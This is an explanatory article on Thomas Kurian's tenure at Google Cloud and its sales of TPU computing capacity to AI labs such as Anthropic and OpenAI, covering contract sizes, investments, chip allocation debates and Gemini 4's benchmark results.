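# Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud and its AI lab customers

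## Who is Thomas Kurian, and how did Google Cloud become a supplier of AI infrastructure?

Thomas Kurian is the chief executive of Google Cloud, the division of Google that sells computing power and business software to other organisations. He previously spent 22 years at Oracle, the database company, where his last role was president of product development, leading a software team of about 35,000 people. Under him, Google Cloud has become a large supplier to AI labs, companies that train their own large AI models. One of them is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini.

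Kurian joined Google in 2018 and has run its cloud division since 2019, so accounts of his tenure begin in either year. Google announced his appointment on 16 November 2018. According to Fox Business' *Google replaces CEO of cloud unit with former Oracle exec* (2018), he was to join on 26 November and take over from Diane Greene early in the new year.

Kurian had not proven that he could build a cloud business when he joined Google. Dave (2018), in *Google Cloud names Thomas Kurian to replace CEO Diane Greene*, reported for Reuters that he had resigned from Oracle that September after struggling to expand its cloud business. His background was also in products rather than sales. In an interview with Vanian (2019), in *Google Cloud’s New Boss on Engineering Google into Enterprise Products*, he placed himself on Oracle's product side. That made him a slightly odd choice, since most observers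 thought a sales organisation was what Google lacked.

### What a cloud company sells

A cloud company owns data centres and sells the use of them at three levels. The lowest level is processors, storage and network capacity, which customers rent and their own engineers manage. The next is platforms, such as databases and tools for building applications, which free developers from looking after machines. The highest is finished software, which in Google's case includes Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Docs. Ben Thompson, who has interviewed Kurian several times for his newsletter Stratechery, put it to Kurian in *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* (April 2026) that margins are highest on finished software and shrink at each level below it, but the machines cost so much that their owner wants them busy all the time.

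Most AI systems run on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed for computer graphics and come mostly from Nvidia. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a TPU does little else. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads data from memory once and passes it through thousands of small arithmetic units, which accumulate the result as the data moves through them. This reduces how often the chip has to access memory. It also uses less precise numbers, of 16 or 8 bits, which are quicker to multiply. Google connects thousands of these chips into a "pod", and a customer can rent a slice of one.

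Google Cloud rents out both kinds of chip. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud Platform CEO Thomas Kurian* (April 2025), Kurian said some customers trained their models on one kind and ran them on the other. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the distinction between training and inference has since influenced how Google designs its chips.

An AI lab can be a tenant of Google Cloud, a supplier to it, or both, as Anthropic is. A tenant rents computing power to train or run its models. Thompson used the word "tenant" for Anthropic in the 2026 interview. A supplier lets Google resell its finished models through Vertex AI, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where customers such as banks and retailers can choose Claude or an open-source model instead of Gemini.

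When an AI lab rents Google's infrastructure, Google earns money from the lab's success, even if the lab's customers have never dealt with Google. Google also helps to sell the models that labs supply for its catalogue, where they are listed next to Gemini. Kurian described this joint selling in Stratechery's 2024 *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian*, saying he had spent part of that day's conference meeting customers together with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

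### The business Kurian took over

Google Cloud was growing fast and losing a lot of money. Alphabet (2021), Google's parent company, reported that the division had revenue of $5.838 billion in 2018 and an operating loss of $4.348 billion, or about 74 cents for every dollar of revenue. In 2019, Kurian's first year in charge, revenue rose 53% to $8.918 billion and the loss grew to $4.645 billion. The loss grew again in 2020, but more slowly than revenue. All these figures include Workspace as well as the business of renting out machines.

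The complaint about Google at the time was that it had good technology but didn't know how to sell it to companies. The product was part of the problem. According to CIO Dive, when Greene took the job she found that it lacked basics such as audit logs and adequate security controls. At Kurian's first big public appearance, in February 2019, an audience member told him that Google had talked for two years about building a sales and support staff, but nobody had seen the market change. Kurian replied that spending on those staff had already quadrupled over three years (Vanian, 2019, *Google Cloud Chief Thomas Kurian Is Going Big on Salespeople*). Greene was in charge during those three years, so Kurian enlarged a build-up that had begun before he arrived.

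Kurian enlarged Google Cloud's sales force a good deal. In July 2019, according to CRN's *Pichai*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company meant to triple its cloud sales force over the next few years. Pichai credited Kurian for the focus on selling, in remarks that Cloud Wars quoted. Kurian wanted salespeople who knew specific industries, such as finance or healthcare. He brought in Amit Zavery, his former deputy at Oracle, and eWEEK's *Kurian’s Enterprise Chops Enable New Deals for Google Cloud* described the arrival of Robert Enslin to run customer operations worldwide.

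Large companies also wanted things that Google's engineers had little interest in building. Kurian told Thompson in 2025 that he had proposed making BigQuery, Google's data-analysis product, work on data stored in other companies' clouds. Colleagues asked if he was serious, since customers could simply copy their data to Google. He went ahead with the policy, which he called "multi-cloud" and dates to 2019, and says the engineers came round once they saw customers adopting it. The story is his own and flatters him, but learning to work with rivals' clouds made it a smaller step for the division to sell rivals' models later.

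Google Cloud made its first quarterly operating profit in the three months to 31 March 2023, earning $191 million on revenue of $7.454 billion, according to Alphabet (2023). Accounting changes probably made that profit come a little early. In the same quarter, Alphabet revised how it divides shared costs among its divisions and recalculated earlier results to match. The new method cut Cloud's loss for the last quarter of 2022 from $480 million to $186 million, and cut its loss in every quarter of that year by at least $225 million. If the old method would have charged Cloud a similar amount extra in early 2023, the first profit would have been a small loss. Alphabet also began to spread the cost of its servers over six years instead of four. Together with a similar change for some network equipment, this reduced depreciation across the whole company by $988 million that quarter, and some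 of that will have helped Cloud. But Cloud's results were improving even when measured by the new method throughout. Its loss had narrowed in each quarter of 2022, from $706 million at the start of the year, so it would have reached a profit anyway.

### AI at Google Cloud Next

Kurian gives the keynote each year at Google Cloud Next, the division's conference, and the order of topics is a fair guide to what he wants customers to buy. In April 2023, Pichai told investors that Google could offer AI developers both its own TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to CRN's *Google’s Big Earnings Takeaways* (2023). Generative AI was the lead topic at the conference that August, where Google introduced its TPU v5e chip.

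By April 2024 the keynote was almost entirely about AI. Thompson asked what an ordinary customer with databases to run should make of that, and Kurian advised him not to read too much into one speech, since hundreds of other sessions covered other subjects. The announcements included TPU v5, new Nvidia systems and Axion, Google's own general-purpose processor, but Kurian put the platform first. He argued that new models arrived every few weeks, so choosing a cloud for its model was like choosing a phone for a camera that changed every two weeks. A company should choose the platform and keep its options open on models. This argument suited Google, whose own model was not yet the most in demand. It also committed Google to offering other labs' models, because customers could not keep their options open on a platform that had only Gemini.

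In April 2025 Google put infrastructure first and had Pichai himself present it, including a new chip called Ironwood. In the Stratechery interview, Kurian based his reasoning on the cost of inference. Engineers can predict fairly well how long a conventional program will run, but nobody knows in advance how much processing a model will need to answer a question, and a company that builds a product on a model pays for that processing every time somebody uses it. Cheaper and more reliable machines therefore matter more as use grows. Kurian said the platform offered more than 200 models by then.

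In April 2026, Google Cloud's main focus became agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a repair visit and checking the stock of parts, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Google Cloud also presented its eighth generation of TPUs as the first with two distinct chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference.

The specifications in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) make it fairly clear why Google split the chips. The 8t can do up to 12.6 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 10.1 for the 8i. The 8i has more memory (288 gigabytes against 216), faster access to it, and three times as much of the small, fast memory on the chip itself. Training runs huge batches of examples through a model at once, so arithmetic speed tends to be the limit. In inference, the chip has to read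 the model and the stored conversation from memory for each new piece of an answer, so memory speed is often the limit.

Google added two more systems on 9 November 2026. The TPU 8i Max has twice the computing power and on-chip memory of the 8i, for models that must work with very long documents or conversations. The TPU 8tx is for confidential work. Companies normally encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a model can process it only after it is decrypted. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) explains that the 8tx has a sealed area in the hardware that isolates both the data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google aims it at governments and regulated companies, but it might also interest an AI lab that rents machines from a competitor.

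None of the four was on general sale in mid-November. Google Cloud marked them all as "coming soon", and Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026) gave 2027 as the date for the two latest. Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, was therefore still the newest that any customer could rent. It followed Trillium, the sixth.

### What was there before him

Google developed the TPU before Kurian joined. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) that Google first designed the chips more than a decade ago for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation. Google began renting them to outsiders in 2018, some months before Kurian arrived. The data centres and the network are older still, and Google Cloud has long shared them with the rest of the company.

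Kurian, speaking of Google as "we", gives much the same explanation of why it was ready for AI. *Google Cloud chief reveals the long game* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that, at a Fortune conference in late 2025, he dated the TPU work to 2014, "a long time before AI was fashionable". He said Google had also foreseen that energy would become a bottleneck and had designed its machines to do as much computing as possible per unit of power. He added that doing AI well means owning every layer, from energy and chips to models and applications, and that only Google owns them all.

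The date is correct. The claim of foresight about energy is harder to accept in full, because Google still ran short of capacity. In April 2025 Kurian expected the shortage to be "resolved shortly", and a year later he told Stratechery that there is never enough capacity. Amazon also designs AI chips and trains models, so whether Google is the "only" company that owns every layer depends on how good one thinks Amazon's chips and models are.

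Thompson gives Kurian more credit than this account does. He thinks Google had great infrastructure for years but lacked the patience to serve other companies, and that Kurian supplied that patience. His evidence comes from before Kurian arrived, when Silicon Valley was full of firms that each made one excellent business application, and Microsoft sold a suite of mediocre ones that worked together. Thompson thinks Google could have tied the excellent ones into a rival suite but "missed the boat" by trying to make everything itself.

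AI gave Google another chance to win the same sort of customer. Kurian said in 2024 that 60% of funded AI start-ups and 90% of AI "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars, were using Google Cloud, which he attributed to the efficiency of its machines. These are Google's own figures, and a company counted as a user may run one job on Google Cloud and the rest on Amazon. Still, these customers care a lot about the price of computing and fairly little about how long Google has been selling to banks.

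Kurian inherited Google's chips and data centres, so it seems fairest to credit him with building much of the organisation that could sell them. He also helped establish its practice of selling to companies that bought from Google's rivals or competed with Google. In 2026 he told Thompson that his team runs the cloud business and also delivers the infrastructure for all of Alphabet. By November 2026, Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms and universities. Some of these customers were putting the chips in their own data centres.

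## What has Google Cloud sold to Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs?

Google supplies TPUs to customers in three ways. It rents out chips that stay in its own data centres, sells complete TPU systems for customers to install at other sites, and sells TPUs through a cloud-computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Kurian described all three at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The article gives Anthropic as an example of a customer for complete systems.

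Renting out TPUs and selling them differ mainly in who pays for the machines. When Google rents them out, it must build and power the data centre, and it recovers the cost over the life of the contract. When it sells a system, the buyer or the buyer's lender pays for the hardware, and someone other than Google provides the building. A lab that used the Blackstone venture would presumably rent from the venture.

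Kurian discussed putting chips at other companies' sites in an April 2026 interview with Stratechery, giving trading firms and national laboratories as examples. Trading firms want the chips close to the exchange because delays cost them money. National laboratories have too much experimental data to move it all into a cloud. Thompson, the interviewer, then asked about AI labs and the push to get TPUs into data centres that may once have been used to mine Bitcoin. Kurian answered, "I would not assume everything you read in the press is true." Thompson replied that Anthropic's announcement, at least, had been a big one. Kurian then confirmed that Google had one version for its own cloud and another for third-party data centres, and said "the machines are identical", but he gave no sites or quantities.

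Google first included sales of TPU systems in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In August, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak estimated that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of these systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc. The figures refer to the electric power the machines can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

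### Anthropic's deals

Anthropic has used Google Cloud since 2023, when the two companies signed a partnership for training and running Anthropic's models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic signs deal with Google Cloud to expand TPU chip capacity*.

On 23 October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a much larger deal, giving Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. The companies valued the deal at "tens of billions of dollars" but gave no exact total. The million chips were a maximum, and Anthropic called the expansion a plan, so outsiders could not tell how much it had committed to buy. Kurian attributed Anthropic's choice to the "strong price-performance and efficiency" its teams had seen with TPUs for several years. In the same announcement, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider".

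On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that manufactures TPUs with Google, for "multiple gigawatts" of the next generation of TPUs, starting in 2027. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's largest computing commitment so far. Anthropic gave demand as the reason, saying its revenue was running at over $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Neither company published a price. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* puts the capacity at five gigawatts.

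Anthropic will get some of this capacity as a cloud service and some as TPUs "supplied through Broadcom", according to Google Cloud (2026). The agreement seems to combine renting out capacity with selling systems. The Next Web (2026) reported that Broadcom has also signed a long-term contract with Google to design and supply future TPUs, and another to provide networking and other components through 2031.

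Broadcom also lets Anthropic delay payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts Anthropic published when it applied to sell shares to the public. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. The equipment is probably the TPUs from the April announcement, since Broadcom is supplying them.

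Lenders may pay for some of the other chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, which Apollo and Blackstone were selling to investors. A company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Augment had no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

### How much Anthropic has committed to pay

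The best-known figure is Anthropic's reported commitment of $200 billion over five years. The Information, a technology news site, reported it in May 2026, citing one person with knowledge of the agreement, and Reuters repeated the report in *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). If the figure was right, Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of the revenue that Google Cloud had under contract but had not yet recognised.

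Anthropic gave its own figures that autumn in the filing for its share sale. The first version, dated 26 October, put its minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion through July 2033, and an amended version a week later raised that to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) traces the commitment to a hosting contract that the companies signed in March 2026 and amended through October. Those amendments probably explain the increase.

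If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic can leave the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Google can count the money as revenue only after it delivers the capacity.

The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, compared with $40 billion a year on The Information's figures. Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this commitment out of its table of contractual obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives, at what price and under what conditions. Some of the money will go to suppliers other than Google.

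The Information's source may have counted part of this later capacity or given the spending Google expected instead of the minimum. Zinner concluded that the filing doesn't show whether the two figures cover the same agreements. It seems safest to treat $121.3 billion as the firm commitment and $200 billion as an unconfirmed report of a somewhat different quantity.

Google's minimum is larger than the $110 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon, which is surprising because Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider in April 2026. The gap is wider when measured per year, because the Amazon contract runs almost three years longer. Sean puts Amazon's share at about $11 billion a year.

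Anthropic can afford the payments for now. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had committed to pay all its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion over the following twelve months. But Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Anthropic disclosed almost all of these terms. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Only four of the eighteen relationships were named by both sides, and neither Google's shareholding nor its cloud contract was among them. Since Anthropic does name Google, Alphabet must have left them out.

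### Google as supplier, investor and competitor

Google also owns part of Anthropic. It had invested about $3 billion when it agreed to put in up to $40 billion more, according to Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years*. Google was to invest $10 billion of that immediately and the other $30 billion if Anthropic met performance milestones.

Anthropic's filing confirms the first part. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, the same month as the hosting contract. Accounts of the second part differ. Zinner reports that Anthropic can request up to $20 billion of further financing until December 2030, while Rijo reports $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets. Anthropic had drawn none of the further financing by the end of June. Its access depends on its revenue over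 the previous twelve months and on conditions in its computing agreements with other companies.

Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, at the offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in the 2 November filing that Google had used it. Any purchase would reduce the further financing by the same amount, so it would bring some of Google's money forward without adding to the total.

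Neither purchase gives Google much formal control. The option covers Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting except where the law requires a vote, and as held mainly by "strategic business partners". The agreements also cap Google's stake at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap. Google's commercial influence is probably greater. Anthropic lists TPUs among the chips it uses, alongside Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Having several suppliers gives it some room to move work if it falls out with one, but it would still owe Google the minimum.

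Computing called the arrangement "very circular" because Google gives money to Anthropic and Anthropic promises to spend money at Google. This is partly right, since Google's $10 billion would cover more than half of an average year's minimum payment. But even with another $20 billion, Google would have supplied about a quarter of the $121.3 billion due over the whole contract. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors and lenders.

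Google Cloud said in April 2026 that thousands of those customers bought Claude through Google, including Shopify and the coding company Cursor. Cloud marketplaces such as Google's and Amazon's brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). When Thompson asked whether Google still won when Anthropic took a deal from Gemini, Kurian replied that Google doesn't see it as "a zero sum".

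He has been more critical of the labs' finances. In the Financial Times' *Google banks on AI edge to catch up to cloud rivals*, he said OpenAI and Anthropic relied on private investors who were close to the limit of what they could invest. He added that a listed company must eventually stop losing money and that a private one can't live on venture capital indefinitely. This concern is reasonable, and it is also a good argument for buying from Google, which funds its models from its own profits. But it is odd coming from Google, which has contracted to receive at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic and may lend it more.

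Regulators have examined Google's partnership with Anthropic but have not stopped it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it did not believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission included the partnership in a study of cloud companies' deals with AI labs. Its staff published a report in January 2025 that raised possible harms to competition, but the study was not an enforcement case. Both reviews came before the 2026 share purchase and the much larger computing contracts, so they are of fairly little use for assessing the current relationship.

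### OpenAI

OpenAI is also a Google Cloud customer, but neither company has published how much it buys. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed in May to rent computing power from Google Cloud. Pichai confirmed the relationship on Alphabet's earnings call in July.

After reports that OpenAI had begun renting Google's own chips, called TPUs, OpenAI told Reuters that it was testing some of them but had no plans to use them at scale. It was therefore probably renting mostly Nvidia GPUs from Google, and it could also get those from other clouds. Google is also unlikely to be OpenAI's main supplier. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers that year, most of it with Microsoft.

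Renting machines to OpenAI is separate from selling OpenAI's models. In an April 2025 interview, *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian on AI Competition, Agents, and Tariffs* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Kurian said OpenAI's was the only rival model missing from Vertex AI, Google's model catalogue. He said he would welcome it, but "it's their decision."

A year later, OpenAI had still not joined. Thompson mentioned reports that its models were very popular on Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent of Vertex AI, and asked if Google would get them as well. Kurian said, "We would love to have them." If the reports were right, OpenAI was willing to sell through a large cloud competitor of Microsoft but had not yet chosen Google, which supports Kurian's account that the decision was OpenAI's. Google has a reason to want the models, since customers who can't get them from Google may take the rest of their business to Amazon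 or Microsoft.

### Other labs, and "nine of the ten"

Kurian made his broadest claim about the labs at the Goldman Sachs conference in September 2025. "If you take the ten largest, nine of them are our customers," he said, according to the transcript in Alphabet's *Thomas Kurian, CEO of Google Cloud* (2025).

Kurian didn't list the labs or say whether he was ranking them by spending, staff, valuation or model quality. He also didn't say whether the ten included Google's own lab, Google DeepMind. He named one lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. SSI had no product on sale at the time, so it would count among the largest labs by valuation but hardly by revenue. Kurian also mentioned LG's AI research arm as a user of Google's infrastructure, and he had named Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney to Kantrowitz that April. He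 gave no quantity or price for any of them.

Meta is another likely member of the nine. In August 2025, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had agreed to a six-year cloud deal with Google worth more than $10 billion. Meta trains its own models and designs its own AI chips with Broadcom. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SSI all belong in the top ten, they would make up four of the nine, and the other five are guesswork.

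The claim may well be true, because a lab can be a "customer" without buying much from Google. In the same talk, Kurian said Google charges for AI in ways that range from renting out chips to monthly subscriptions for each employee. A lab that trained its models entirely on Amazon's machines and paid Google for office software would still be a customer. Labs also tend to rent from whichever cloud has chips available, so many will have an account with every large provider, and Amazon or Microsoft could perhaps make a similar claim.

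In April 2026 Kurian told Stratechery that "most of the large AI labs use our stack". He said some used both TPUs and Gemini, while others used TPUs and bought Google's security products to protect their own models.

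## Why does Kurian sell computing power to Gemini's competitors?

In an April 2026 Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked Kurian whether it was still a win for Google when Anthropic took deals from Gemini. Kurian thought it was and gave several reasons. Some are better than others, and one supports a different kind of sale from the ones Google has made to Anthropic.

### Earning from every layer

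Kurian's direct answer was revenue. Google sells chips, models and security products separately, so it earns money from a lab that runs on TPUs even when a customer chooses that lab's model over Gemini. He said this money helps fund Google's research. At the end of the interview, he added that doing AI well takes a lot of investment, and that to invest you need to "monetize in as many different ways as possible".

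When a customer chooses a rival model over Gemini, how much Google still earns depends on where that model runs. If a bank chooses Claude and Anthropic serves it from Google's TPUs, Google loses the model sale but is paid for the use of its chips. If Anthropic serves the bank from Amazon's chips, Google gets little beyond a small gain on its Anthropic shares. Kurian didn't say how often each happens, or how much more Google would have earned from Gemini.

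Some evidence suggests that selling Claude helps Google's own platform. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a 2026 analysis by Kan, Brookhart and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that growth in direct sales of Gemini to developers had slowed, while Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) was doing better because it also sold models like Claude. Refusing to rent computing power to Anthropic might have slowed it down, but Anthropic already had access to Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so Google would still have had to compete with it and would have lost the rental income.

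Research money takes a long time to turn into chips. In an October 2026 podcast interview, Pichai said Google's computing supply at the time reflected choices he made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). On that schedule, the rent Anthropic pays in 2026 could buy Google DeepMind more chips in about 2028, but it can't replace the chips Anthropic is using now.

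### Chips that would be idle at night

Chatbot use falls at night, so a company that made TPUs only for its own products would leave some of them unused then. Kurian said Google can offer that capacity to outside customers at "spot" prices, which are lower because the cloud company can take the capacity back at short notice.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Google needs 100 chips for its own products during a 12-hour day and only 40 during a 12-hour night. It has to own 100, so 60 sit idle every night, which wastes 720 of the 2,400 chip-hours available each day. If Google rents out those 60 chips every night at $1 per chip per hour, it earns an extra $720 a day from machines it had to buy anyway.

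Suppose an AI lab wants 60 chips day and night for five years. Google needs its idle chips back every morning, so it has to buy 60 more for the lab. The lab keeps the new chips busy, but Google's original 100 still sit idle for a total of 720 chip-hours a night. The contract may be very profitable, but it does nothing about the problem Kurian described.

However, Kurian said in September 2026 that five-year commitments made up most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Spot rentals could still fill many idle hours while adding little to that total, since they are short and cheap. But they don't explain why Google promised Anthropic more than a gigawatt of capacity. The argument about idle hours is also weaker in a shortage, because DeepMind could use some of them for its own research.

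### Larger orders and other companies' data centres

Kurian's argument about volume fits long contracts much better. He said selling TPUs to outsiders makes Google a bigger buyer, which gets it better terms from suppliers and lowers its costs. When a lab commits for five years, Google can place large orders well ahead and spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips. The argument seems right, although Kurian didn't say how much Google saves. Google presumably passes some of the saving on to Anthropic in lower prices.

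Google could get some of that volume from customers that don't compete with Gemini, such as trading firms, but AI labs buy far more. Kan and colleagues estimated that Google was directly selling Anthropic more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from mid-2026 to the end of 2027. That excludes the hundreds of thousands it already rents to Anthropic.

Kurian also said that Google's cash flow is different when it puts TPUs in other companies' data centres, because it doesn't have to make the capital investment itself. Google has since extended this to a rival cloud. Oracle, Kurian's former employer, will offer TPUs in 2027, according to *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026).

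These sales help Google if it is short of money, buildings or electricity, but not much if it is short of chips. Thompson asked whose share of manufacturing capacity the TPUs for outside data centres came from, and Kurian said they were "part of global allocation". So a TPU that goes to an outside data centre is one that Google can't install in its own, unless the extra orders persuade manufacturers to make more.

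### How Google divides its chips

Kurian said Google runs "a balanced portfolio" when it divides scarce chips between its own needs and its customers'. He said the cloud business uses its computing power to sell Gemini itself, run Gemini inside other products such as its security tools, and rent out machines. He and the other executives meet Pichai regularly to balance these uses and to weigh Cloud's needs against those of DeepMind and the consumer products. Thompson pointed out that Microsoft had recently given its cloud less capacity because its own products needed it. Kurian didn't say what Google would do in that position, or what share each use received.

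Pichai was a little more specific at the April 2026 conference, where he said half of Google's capital spending was going to Cloud, according to Thompson's introduction to the interview. Outside labs get only part of that half, because Cloud also runs Gemini for businesses. In July, Pichai told investors that Google served most cloud customers by using its chips mainly to run its own models, according to *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026). The labs' share is therefore probably well below half, but Google hasn't published it.

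On the same call, Pichai said Google's first priority was giving the developers of its most advanced models what they needed to compete. Google was increasingly looking to place TPUs in other data centres for customers who wanted raw computing power.

Pichai said in the October interview that Google allocates computing power to DeepMind's research first, then plans for its other businesses. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues" at Cloud, but didn't say how much. He said new customers would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, and that Google had itself leased short-term capacity over the previous year to help some customers. 龙's longer account in Chinese, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, reported that Pichai also thought some scarcity was good for researchers because it pushed them to find more efficient methods. DeepMind presumably doesn't get all the computing power it asks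 for.

Kurian told Thompson it was "overly simplistic" to think that giving chips to one user means taking them from another. That is hard to reconcile with Pichai's account, at least in the short run, because if Cloud loses revenue whenever DeepMind gets more chips, the two are competing for the same supply. Kurian's view is more plausible over several years, since revenue from outside customers can pay for chips that Google wouldn't otherwise have bought.

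### The SemiAnalysis criticism

On 5 August 2026, Google announced a change in DeepMind's leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message from Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

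Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to co-found Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as an investor and supplier of computing power. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months late by then. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

Two days later, Kan and colleagues argued that Google had given up on leading in AI so that it could make money from its cloud. They wrote that Google had sold huge amounts of computing power to Gemini's strongest competitors, on long contracts that left DeepMind no hope of getting it back. They said Meta and SpaceX also sell spare capacity but can reclaim it for their own researchers. They thought Cloud and Gemini had been fighting over chips and that "Thomas Kurian won". They gave Google zero chance of ever having the best model again.

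They also thought they knew why Google had made this choice. They estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year, and forecast that Cloud's AI infrastructure business with outside customers would reach almost $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. They added that Kurian is not "AGI pilled", slang for believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is coming soon and matters more than anything else.

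SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of chip shipments and AI revenue to investors and advertises them throughout the article, so it has an incentive to reach striking conclusions. But it also follows chip supply more closely than most outsiders.

The criticism is most convincing on long contracts. Pichai can give DeepMind priority when Google plans its capacity two or three years ahead. But if DeepMind then needs far more than Google planned, Google can't easily take back chips it has promised to Anthropic, and it can't take back chips it has sold. It would have to rent capacity from another company or turn away new customers. Google has accepted this risk in return for predictable revenue.

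There is much less evidence for the story of an internal contest. Kan and colleagues cited no document or named source for it. They first claimed that Kurian had clearly won, but by the middle of the article they wrote that he had "likely" won. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were not connected. Nolan linked the restructuring to late models and departing staff. Pichai told staff at the time that Google had the computing power to compete.

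Kurian also needs Gemini to be good, because his division sells it. In April he said that his staff sat next to Hassabis's team and that the tasks customers wanted done went into Gemini's training. He and DeepMind may still fight over chips, but he has a reason not to want DeepMind to end up with too few.

Chips may not have been Gemini's main problem either. Kan and colleagues also blamed a slow and bureaucratic culture, noting that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but couldn't release it. More TPUs wouldn't have fixed that. They pointed to slower growth in Gemini use as well. The number of tokens (pieces of text) that developers processed through Google each minute grew 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and 38% in the second. But it rose by six billion in both quarters, from 10 billion to 16 billion and then to 22 billion.

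Their evidence about Kurian's beliefs is thin. They cited his remarks that TPUs were becoming general-purpose infrastructure for customers such as the trading firm Citadel, and that Google is a "platform" company. Both remarks are about who buys Google's products, and someone who expected AGI within two years could have said the same to a potential customer. Hassabis, by contrast, told staff in August that he believed AGI was close.

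### How Gemini 4 turned out

The forecast that Google would never again have the best model was proved wrong in less than twelve weeks. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models on a common set of tasks, published its first results for the new generation on 30 September 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, according to its report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon produced 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, but its tokens were cheaper. With Google's half-price launch offer, a task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on GPT-6 Astra. At the standard price, a task on Argon would cost $3.98.

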